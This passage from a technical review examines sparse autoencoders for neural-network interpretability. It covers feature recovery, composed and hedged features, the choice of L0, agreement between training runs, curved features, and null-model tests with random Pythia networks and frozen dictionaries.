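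For one basis, 95.4% of the codes had the same eight active elements that had generated the patch, and all of them did after the researchers removed very small coefficients. The elements learned from compressed patches of photographs look random, as Hillar and Sommer illustrate. Isely and colleagues recovered their meaning by correlating the codes with 10,000 uncompressed patches, much as physiologists map a cell's receptive field. Interpreting an SAE fitted to a language model is similar, because an element's direction means little until one sees which inputs activate it. No small set of elements rebuilds photographs exactly, so the theorems give no guarantees for them.

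Cunningham and colleagues built on an earlier experiment that tried an SAE with an L1 penalty on artificial activations. Its designers drew 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions and generated inputs with about five active features each, with some features more common than others. To measure recovery, they found the highest cosine similarity between each true direction and any dictionary element, then averaged these values over all 512 features. This mean maximum cosine similarity is 1 for a perfect dictionary and would be about 0.19 for 512 random directions.

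The SAE recovered nearly all the features when λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3, a tenfold range. With a weaker penalty, it could reconstruct the activations well and still learn the wrong elements, so low reconstruction error didn't show that it had recovered the features. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many elements as there were features also worked, though larger ones needed a stronger penalty. An autoencoder with noisy inputs and no penalty recovered the features too, as Bricken and colleagues' work on noise would suggest, but only in a narrower range of noise levels.

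The true features of a small language model were unknown, so the designers compared dictionaries of different sizes with one another, reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. The mean maximum cosine similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. Either the model had more features than the largest dictionary could hold, or its activations differed from the artificial ones in some other way.

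Cunningham and colleagues had to judge their dictionaries for the Pythia language models by other means. They asked GPT-4 to describe the text that activates an element, then scored the description by how well a model could use it to predict the element's activity on other text. In early layers, the SAE's elements scored well above single units, random directions and principal components. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. They also changed which name a Pythia model used to complete a sentence by editing its activations along chosen elements. This took fewer edits than with principal components, while an autoencoder trained without the penalty had no such advantage. The penalty is therefore useful, but a high score for interpretability doesn't show that an element is one of the network's own features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees* adds the converse, that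 a sparse description, where one exists, is not guaranteed to be interpretable.

### Combinations in place of their parts

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained SAEs learn elements for combinations such as "red triangle" instead of their parts. Their data had two sets of two features, and each input contained one feature from each set, like a colour and a shape. They trained a toy network to compress the four features into two dimensions, and it gave each set its own axis, with the set's two features in opposite directions. They then fitted SAEs to these two-dimensional activations.

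The SAEs learned elements along the diagonals, one for each of the four combinations, at every learning rate and penalty that Anders and colleagues tried. Occasionally an SAE found true features, but another run with the same settings found combinations at a lower loss. An extra penalty on overlap between elements didn't help, because the four diagonals form the same cross as the four true directions, turned by 45 degrees.

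The size of the incentive depends on how the amounts of the two features vary. Let their values be *a* and *b*, with *a* the larger. The coefficients sum to *a* + *b* for elements along the axes and to 1.41*a* for elements along the diagonals. If the two values are always equal, the diagonals reduce the penalty by 29%. If each value falls anywhere between 0 and 1 independently of the other, the diagonals reduce the penalty by only 6% on average, but the SAEs in this case learned the combinations even more cleanly.

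Anders and colleagues then let three quarters of the inputs contain a single feature. More SAEs found the true features, but many still learned combinations. Diagonal elements raise the penalty on a single-feature input by 41%. If the feature values are independent, the true features should therefore have the lower penalty unless more than about 78% of inputs are combinations. Only 25% were combinations here, so the objective doesn't explain why many SAEs still learned them, and training probably got stuck at a worse solution.

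Anders and colleagues expect the problem to be less severe in richer data. Two sets of two features give only four combinations, the same as the number of features, so an SAE can give each combination its own element. With larger sets, the combinations far outnumber the features, and each combination is rare. They also expect exceptions, such as two features that rarely occur with any others.

### How many elements should be active

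Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, the average number of active elements. They treat L0 as a free choice and consider an SAE better if it reconstructs better at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE learns wrong elements if its L0 differs from that value.

They began with five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each was present in 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, and one of the five tended to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active elements learned the features exactly. The researchers then lowered the average to 1.8 and started the SAE at the correct solution. Training moved it away from that solution, and the elements for the other four features each absorbed part of the feature that tended to occur with them.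 When the researchers reversed the correlation, the same elements absorbed a negative part of that feature.

For example, suppose an SAE can use only one element on an input that contains feature A, and feature B is also present on 80% of such inputs, with the value 1. An element that represents only A leaves an average squared error of 0.8. Adding 0.8 of B's direction to the element reduces the average error to 0.16, even though the reconstruction is now wrong on every such input, because B is always either fully present or absent. In a language model, such mixing would put a little of every correlated feature into an element. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of an element for French poetry that also contains a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

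They repeated the test with 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73 and an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88 when both were limited to five active elements. A plot of error against L0 would therefore lead a researcher to reject the correct dictionary. The low L0 had the worst effect on the elements for the most common features. When L0 was too high, the SAE also learned some mixed elements but kept many correct ones. Lowering L0 during training from too high to the correct value still gave the right features, but raising it from too low did not.

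Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding the correct L0 without knowing the features by measuring the average overlap between pairs of dictionary elements. Mixed elements overlap more because they share parts, and in the toy model the overlap was lowest at the true L0. This test could mislead in a layer in superposition, where the true directions also overlap. Stronger evidence comes from Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model, where the L0 chosen this way matched the one at which small sets of elements best detected known concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active elements.

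A dictionary with too few elements has a similar effect. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer elements than there are features merges parts of correlated features, and that the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, causes this. They think both conditions, too few elements and correlated features, almost certainly hold in language models. They propose an improved form of the matryoshka SAE as a partial remedy.

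### Different dictionaries from the same data

If an SAE met the conditions for unique recovery, training it twice from different random starts would give the same elements. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each element in one SAE with an element in the other to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 32,768 elements trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the elements were shared, and for SAEs with 131,000 elements trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

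Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of each one's elements appeared in no other. One innocent explanation for the differences between runs is that the model has many more features than the SAE has elements, and each run picks a different subset of them, as the narrow toy networks of Guo and colleagues did. But if all the features were equally likely to be picked, a feature found by one run would have a 42% probability of appearing in each other run, and only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, of a run's elements would be missing from all eight others.

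A large share of the elements must therefore be nearly unique to their run. They could be very rare features drawn from an enormous pool, or arbitrary ways of dividing the activations. The rarest elements were the least likely to be shared, which fits an enormous pool, but many unshared elements were active more often than the shared ones. Unshared elements also scored lower on interpretability on average, though many had clear descriptions.

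Agreement between runs rose with longer training, which suggests that some of the SAEs hadn't finished learning, and fell with larger dictionaries. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement in smaller L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2. Allowing more active elements lowered the agreement, so too low an L0 is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's elements as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses.

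### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE gives each feature a single direction and an amount. That doesn't suit a variable such as an object's pose, which a network might represent as a circle in two dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies what SAEs do with such features.

Four elements, pointing both ways along two axes, are enough to rebuild every point on a circle. A point on an axis needs one coefficient of 1, but a point halfway between axes needs two of 0.71. The L1 penalty averages 1.27λ over the circle. With many elements spread around the circle, every point lies close to one of them and the average penalty approaches λ. Michaud and colleagues found that trained SAEs tile the circle, with each element covering a shorter arc as the dictionary grows. An SAE can thus use dozens of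 elements, each rarely active, to represent one feature that is always active.

Tiling could also use up elements that rarer features need. Michaud and colleagues treat this as an allocation problem. An SAE with *N* elements assigns nᵢ to feature *i*, which adds pᵢL(nᵢ) to the total loss, where pᵢ is the feature's frequency and *L* is the loss that remains on it. If every feature were a single direction, the loss would be lowest with one element for each of the *N* most common features. They then assumed that frequency falls with rank *i* as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a curved feature falls as n^−β. When β is smaller than α, elements accumulate on the common curved features, and the number of features the SAE finds grows only as N raised to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). In a simulation with one very common curved feature, an SAE with 100 million elements found only 3 million features.

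It is not yet known whether real SAEs are in this regime. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from the frequencies of elements in SAEs trained on Gemma, which would put the SAEs in the bad regime. But the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and their formula gives the slope as −(1 + α), so α would be negative and the SAEs would be in the harmless regime. They stress that absorption and tiling also distort these frequencies.

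Their main reply to the worry is an experiment in which the points lay at different distances from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, as they would if the feature varied in strength. Adding elements then stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension, probably because of their one-step encoder. An element that covers only a short arc needs a high threshold, and a threshold that selects the right arc for strong activations excludes weak ones altogether. Sparse coding with an inner loop doesn't have this limitation, and could still lower its penalty by tiling. In the Gemma SAEs, few elements had the kind of close neighbour that tiling would produce. In SAEs trained on the image network Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction did, though some of these may be plain duplicates.

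### Features that are usually present

A feature that is present in most inputs isn't sparse, and the penalty can lead an SAE to represent its absence instead. Suppose a feature is present in 90% of inputs, always with the value 1. An element for it would incur an average penalty of 0.9λ. The SAE can instead add the feature's direction to the constant *c* and use an element with the opposite direction that is active only on the 10% of inputs without the feature. The average penalty is then 0.1λ.

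A variable such as a token's distance from the start of a document is always present and can take any value, so no choice of constant makes it sparse. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, representing it with one element gives an average penalty of 0.5λ. Using two elements, for "above the middle" and "below the middle", reduces the penalty to 0.25λ, but one of them is active on every input. A TopK SAE always has to use one of its *k* active elements for such a variable. Dense elements in a trained SAE may therefore reflect dense variables in the activations rather than a fault of training.

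### Variation that a sparse code discards

Variation can also be spread too thinly for an SAE to represent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, considered activations on text in which a model reasons step by step. They modelled these as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with the wording and the order of the steps:

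h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the cue's direction and *g* is random and spread evenly over many other directions. They gave the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one element for each direction, so that only the L1 penalty could cause losses.

Suppose a = b = 1, *g* is spread over 100 directions and λ = 0.4. The penalty removes every coefficient below 0.2 and shrinks the rest by 0.2, so the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. The other part carries as much total energy as the cue, but its coefficients are typically about 0.1, so about 95% of them become zero and the SAE loses 92% of that part's variation. Ma and colleagues proved that the energy that survives falls exponentially with the number of directions, and they proved a similar result for TopK codes.

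Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. Researchers had identified "reasoning features" by looking for elements that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. Ma and colleagues selected such elements in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each element into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the elements became active. For the remaining elements they examined, a language model could write text without reasoning that activated the element, or reword reasoning so that the element became inactive. None met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict, because an element's activity can't depend on wording at all, and they describe the mathematical model as simplified. The experiments tested only these elements, so the model may still represent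 reasoning in another way.

Changing the assumption about what a feature is can avoid both tiling and this loss. Michaud and colleagues write the activations as a sum of rare features that can each occupy several dimensions. A matching penalty would be proportional to the length of each feature's vector of coefficients instead of the sum of their absolute values. The penalty would then be λ at every point on a circle, so additional elements would not reduce it. In the example with the cue, the part spread over 100 directions has a length of about 1, and it would shrink to about 0.8, like the cue, instead of almost disappearing. Features would still have to be rare, and someone would have to decide in advance, or learn from the data, which directions belong together.

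## Tests of whether the sparse structure comes from the data, the training or the method

Training an SAE forces its code to be sparse, even on noise. When researchers fit an SAE to a language model, the structure in its code could therefore come from the text, the network's training or the SAE itself. To separate these sources, they use null models, which are comparison cases that lack the property they are testing for. Olshausen and Field used an early null model in 1996, a random basis whose coefficients had a kurtosis of 7.0 before any learning.

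| Null model | What it removes | What a result shows if it clearly beats the null model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian vectors in place of activations | Rare features | The sparsity doesn't come only from the penalty |
| A network with random weights | Training | The text and the architecture don't produce the result by themselves |
| Random vectors in place of token embeddings | The text | The result depends on what the network reads |
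| A dictionary of random directions | Learned elements | The activations favour particular directions |

A null model is useful only if it matches the real case in respects other than the one being tested. Deng and colleagues, for instance, used standard Gaussian noise, which can make activations that vary mostly in a few directions look sparse by comparison. Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations removes this false difference.

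### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted SAEs to five versions of the Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the trained model
- a re-randomised model, with Gaussian random numbers in every weight matrix that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights
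- a re-randomised model that kept the trained token embeddings and the trained output matrix
- the model at step 0, before any training
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector for every token it read, so that the same word had a different vector each time

They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream using 100 million tokens of web text, with *k* = 32 and 64 elements per dimension. Results were similar in a subset of the experiments repeated with a billion tokens, and in experiments on the 160-million-parameter model with 16 to 128 elements per dimension and with *k* = 16.

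To measure interpretability, they sampled 100 elements from each SAE and scored a language model's descriptions of them, much as Cunningham and colleagues had. Here the language model used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of examples had activated the element. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

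In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained networks about equally well, but often did much worse on the noise control. The re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did, possibly because their weights had the same scale as the trained ones.

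The noise control was bound to score near chance on interpretability because its activations don't depend on which words the text contains, so no description of the text could predict them. This result shows that the scoring method doesn't give arbitrary elements high scores, but it doesn't show what training adds.

Heap and colleagues expected the elements from random networks to be simpler, so they also measured how widely each element's activity was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is zero for an element that responds to a single token and two bits for one that responds equally to four. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth, so their elements mostly responded to one token or a few. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its elements responded to arbitrary tokens. High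 entropy is therefore a sign of abstract elements only when the elements are also interpretable.

If the text supplies the structure, the SAE should learn single-token elements. In every random version, each token has a fixed vector, so the stream before the first layer holds one of about 50,000 vectors at each position. An SAE with one element per token could represent each vector exactly with one active element. The SAE for the smallest model had 512 × 64 = 32,768 elements, fewer than there are tokens, while the SAE for the largest had 4,096 × 64 = 262,144. This difference may help explain why random networks scored worse in small models, although the experiments didn't vary the number of elements separately from model size.

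The result concerns the scores more than SAEs. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the current title refers to the metrics, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained networks than from random ones. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring pipeline. The account is second-hand and includes no measurements, but it fits the difference in entropy, which the interpretability score did not reflect.

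### How a random network could have sparse activations

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. A random network may preserve sparse structure that is already in its input, or it may create such structure. The case for preservation is simple for a linear layer. Suppose the input to the layer is a sparse sum of feature directions plus a little noise *e*, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix *A*:

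h = Wx + e

Ah = (AW)x + Ae

The feature values *x* are the same in both lines. The layer changes the directions from the columns of *W* to the columns of *AW*, but each feature is active on exactly the same inputs as before. For example, an element that responds only to the word "dog" in the input has a counterpart in the output that also responds only to "dog". This requires no training, though directions that were far apart in the input may overlap more in the output.

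Real layers aren't linear, so Heap and colleagues looked at a small example with three sparse features in two dimensions. The data points lay mostly along three arms, one for each feature. After the points passed through a random two-layer ReLU network, they still lay along arms, with fewer points between the arms than before, so the network seemed to sharpen the structure as well as preserve it.

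A ReLU can also produce non-Gaussian activity from Gaussian inputs. A Gaussian variable with mean zero has an excess kurtosis of 0, but after a ReLU it is zero half the time and has an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. The next layer computes weighted sums of many such values, which are closer to Gaussian, but a narrow network may not remove the effect completely.

To compare the two explanations, they generated artificial activations from known sparse features. They passed these, and Gaussian inputs with the same mean and standard deviation, through a random two-layer network. They then fitted SAEs before and after the network and compared how sparse each SAE's code could be at a given accuracy. Before the network, the code could be much sparser for the data with sparse features than for the Gaussian data. After the network, the difference was small. The random network's outputs had a fairly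 sparse description whatever the input, which supports the idea that random networks create structure.

When the test was repeated on GloVe word vectors, their codes before the network were again sparser than those of Gaussian vectors with the same mean and variance, but the gap was smaller than in the artificial data. After the random network, the codes for both became sparser at the same accuracy. Some of the initial gap could come from the word vectors varying more in some directions than in others, because the Gaussian vectors are described only as having the same mean and variance.

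These experiments partly support each explanation, and Heap and colleagues left open which matters more in a transformer. A transformer probably preserves more of its input than their small network did, because each layer adds its output to a residual stream that already includes the token embeddings. None of their five versions of Pythia combined random weights with random token vectors. That combination would show how much sparse structure a random transformer creates when its input has none.

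### Tests on which trained and random networks differ

*Towards Monosemanticity* had made a similar comparison by applying dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer and to a copy with the entries of each weight matrix shuffled. Shuffling kept the individual weights but destroyed their arrangement. Many elements from the shuffled network responded to a single token, and the others were hard to interpret. As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, automated interpretability scores also separated the trained network from the shuffled one. This agrees with their own finding that the gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models.

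Researchers can run a test without descriptions written by a language model if they know in advance which properties a network should represent. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used transformers trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. A transcript lists only the moves, so the network has to work out the position of the pieces. The researchers fitted SAEs to the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers and looked for elements that matched properties such as "there is a knight on f3".

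Coverage is the F1 score of the element that best detects each property, averaged over the properties. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases the element finds. Board reconstruction measures how well a method's elements predict complete positions in 1,000 new games, using only elements that are right at least 95% of the time about some property. The table shows the best result for each method.

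| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear classifier trained with the right answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The difference is far larger than in the Pythia experiments. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from board games because its concepts are rare and correspond to words, while a useful concept in a game needn't be rare. Othello supports this, because the game starts with four discs and each move adds one. After 30 moves, 34 of the 128 properties of the form "there is a black (or white) disc on this square" are true at once. A random network can pass on the identity of each move but doesn't compute the position, and the scores measure only the position.

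Linear classifiers could recover almost complete information about the board from the trained networks, but for many board properties, no single SAE element corresponded well. These properties may be too common for a sparse code, as in the earlier example of a feature present in most inputs, or the SAE may have represented them with combinations of elements.

The effects of training might also appear in how a network computes, even where its activations look like those of a random network. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with the one behind the Pythia experiments, fitted one SAE to the input of a feedforward layer and another to its output. They then asked how many input elements each output element depended on. For example, an output element for "French legal text" would ideally depend on the input elements for "French" and "legal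 text" and on almost no others.

They measured this dependence with the Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one output element per small change in one input element. Both SAEs had *k* = 32, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries could be nonzero for a token. To the usual reconstruction errors they added a penalty on the absolute values of these entries:

(λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

The method puts an L1 penalty on the connections between elements, whereas ordinary SAEs impose sparsity only on the elements. With a moderate penalty weight λ, most connection entries fell close to zero. Reconstruction and the model's performance worsened only slightly, and the elements were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

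A sparse Jacobian produced by a penalty is weak evidence by itself of sparse structure in the model, so Farnik and colleagues repeated the procedure on Pythia models with re-randomised weights. The trained models had fewer large Jacobian entries than the random ones. The gap was fairly small with ordinary SAEs, which lack the penalty, but adding the penalty reduced the number of large entries much more in the trained models. The trained layers could therefore be described with fewer connections than the random layers.

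If a random layer were just a matrix *A*, as in the linear argument, each input direction would map to one output direction, and each output element would depend mainly on one input element. The Jacobian would then be very sparse without any training. But the Jacobians of random layers were less sparse than those of trained ones, which suggests that the random layers' nonlinearity mixes features. This agrees with the toy experiment, in which a random network largely erased the difference between sparse and Gaussian inputs.

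A slope describes only the effect of small changes, but the connections were mostly linear. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input element by 1 (a typical active value was 2.5), the Jacobian predicted the size of the output change nearly exactly in 97.7% of cases. They measured sparsity by counting the Jacobian entries above fixed thresholds, so a network could also look sparser because its connections were weaker overall. They call their comparison with random networks preliminary, and their method handles only one feedforward layer at a time.

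### Dictionaries with random parts

Besides randomising the weights of the network under study, researchers can keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by testing whether SAEs that reconstruct data well also recover its features, using data whose features were known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input, and gave each SAE 3,200 elements and the correct average L0 of 20.

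When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For the BatchTopK SAE, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any element. When some features were much more common than others, as seems likely in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

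The test was difficult because the data had 100 dimensions, and the compressed-sensing bound with *C* = 1 requires 20 × ln(3,200/20), or about 101. But the TopK SAE recovered the equally common features, so the other three failures in that setting can't be due to the data.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence about where the sparse structure comes from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given input typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, so that one direction can account for 0.34², or about 12%, of the input's squared length. With 20 elements, an SAE can rebuild much of an input without finding the features that produced it.

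Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 elements for 2,304 dimensions, and compared them with three restricted versions. In the frozen decoder version, they fixed the dictionary elements at random directions and trained the encoder. In the frozen encoder version, they fixed the encoder directions, which determine what each element responds to, at random and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, the elements could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

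The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the fully trained ones. With an average of 160 active elements, a soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE. For BatchTopK SAEs, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for interpretability and the fully trained version 0.90, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The soft-frozen SAEs matched the fully trained ones or did slightly better on a test of causal editing, which measures whether changing some elements can alter one fact, such as the country that Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

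The fully frozen versions did worse on some tests. SAEs with frozen decoders explained 58% of the variance, and those with frozen encoders explained 60%. In causal editing, frozen decoders scored 0.57–0.62 and frozen encoders 0.63, against 0.72–0.74 for full training. But at detecting a concept such as sentiment with a single element, a frozen decoder reached 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, and a frozen encoder reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues think the size of the dictionary helps, since some of its tens of thousands of elements will match a concept by chance.

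The soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal, so it is a weaker null model than its name suggests. A unit-length element with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 in any direction at right angles to it. It can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature, whereas the nearest of 73,728 random directions in this space would have a similarity below 0.1. The SAE with a frozen decoder is closer to a random dictionary, but its encoder still learns which inputs should activate each element.

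These results show that a high score for interpretability or detection can't establish that an SAE has found the right directions. They don't show that trained SAEs find nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe the results as a criticism of the evaluation methods. Scores for reconstruction and causal editing differed between trained and fully frozen SAEs, but hardly differed between trained and soft-frozen ones.

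Agreement between SAEs trained from different random starts must also be compared with chance, because any two large dictionaries will contain some similar elements. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each agreement score with the score for random dictionaries. With limited computation, reconstruction could seem to have stopped improving while the similarity between decoders stayed within 1.5% of the random value. The kind of similarity score earlier researchers used to judge recovery can therefore look meaningful when it's barely above chance.

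### Structure that the network doesn't use

Even if structure in the activations passes every null-model test above, the network may not use it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help to describe the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which are the variables that the model's later computations depend on.

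The simplest example is a network that receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, which always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but whose calculation treats them as unrelated. If a layer only rotates the pair, the curve is still there in the activations, and an SAE will divide it into segments. The segments reflect real structure in the data but have no role in the computation. A commenter pointed out that looking at several layers doesn't solve this, because the rotated curve appears in each of them, and the post's writers agreed that this is true of the standard versions of multi-layer methods.

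A network can also create structure that it doesn't use. Suppose a layer has to compute *x*² for *x* between 0 and 3, and does so approximately with three ReLU units:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

The sum is exact at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and slightly too high in between. For x = 3, the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The later layers read only the direction (1, 2, 2), but three other directions, (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), can rebuild every activation exactly. They correspond to "x is above 0", "x is above 1" and "x is above 2". An SAE that found these three directions would reconstruct the activations well and its elements would have clear descriptions, but none of them would lie along the direction that the network uses.

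In this case, the right direction can be found by using information about the rest of the network. The output is the sum of the activations multiplied by 1, 2 and 2, so its gradient (the list of slopes with respect to the activations) is (1, 2, 2) for every input. The gradient gives the right direction directly, but the activations alone give no reason to prefer it.

Researchers can also test an element by changing the activations along it and watching the output. In the example, a change along (2, −1, 0) has no effect, since 2 − 2 = 0, so the network doesn't use that direction. But a change along (1, 0, 0) affects the output even though the later layers read a different direction. Interventions can therefore rule out directions that have no effect more easily than they can identify the right ones. The causal editing scores of the soft-frozen SAEs show the same problem in a language model.

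Interventions still provide evidence that activations can't. Suppose an element responds to Arabic script and also raises the probability of Arabic words as the next token. The agreement between what activates the element and what it does can't come from the SAE, because the SAE's training includes no information about later layers or the network's predictions. In the one-layer study, some elements from the trained network passed this kind of test.

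How much this matters depends on what researchers want to know. One commenter argued that it is valuable to know that a network represents "red" and "square", even if the network has a separate feature for each and the SAE found a combined "red square" element. The post had objected that this kind of defence would apply equally to the individual units, which represent the activations perfectly. It also accepted that its examples are "not a knockdown argument" against methods that look only at activations, since nobody yet knows how often real networks resemble those examples.

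### An experiment that could separate the three sources

No comparison described so far varies the data, the training and the method together. An experiment could do this with transformers trained on artificial sequences, if the researchers generate the sequences from hidden variables that they control. They would fit SAEs at the same reconstruction error in every condition and measure how well the elements recover the known variables, without relying on descriptions. The three explanations predict different results:

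| Change | Structure comes from the data | Structure comes from training | Structure comes from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the hidden variables common | Disappears | Can remain | Remains |
| Give the network random weights | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Keep the inputs but train for a task that needs other variables | Remains | Changes | Remains |
| Replace activations with Gaussian noise with the same covariances | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |

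Changing the task while keeping the inputs the same is the most informative comparison, because it separates what a sequence contains from what the network has learned to use. Brill expects good features to depend on both the data and the task, since a network should keep the variation that matters for its task and filter out the rest. On that view, the data and training explanations can both be right, because the data determine which rare variables are available and training determines which of them the network computes or keeps.

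The board-game models come closest to this design. One could train two networks on the same Othello transcripts, one to predict the next legal move and the other to report only the square played three moves earlier. Only the first task depends on the colours of the discs. If SAE elements for the colours appeared only in the first network, they would come from training. If they appeared in both, the network's architecture and the sequence of moves would be enough to produce them, although the random network's poor scores make that unlikely.

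Researchers can't make disc colours rare in the transcripts without changing the game, so the first row of the table needs artificial data. For language models, they would also have to replace the known variables with properties chosen in advance, such as grammatical roles that a network must infer from context. These should not include properties that a single token reveals, because random networks already pass tests based on those.
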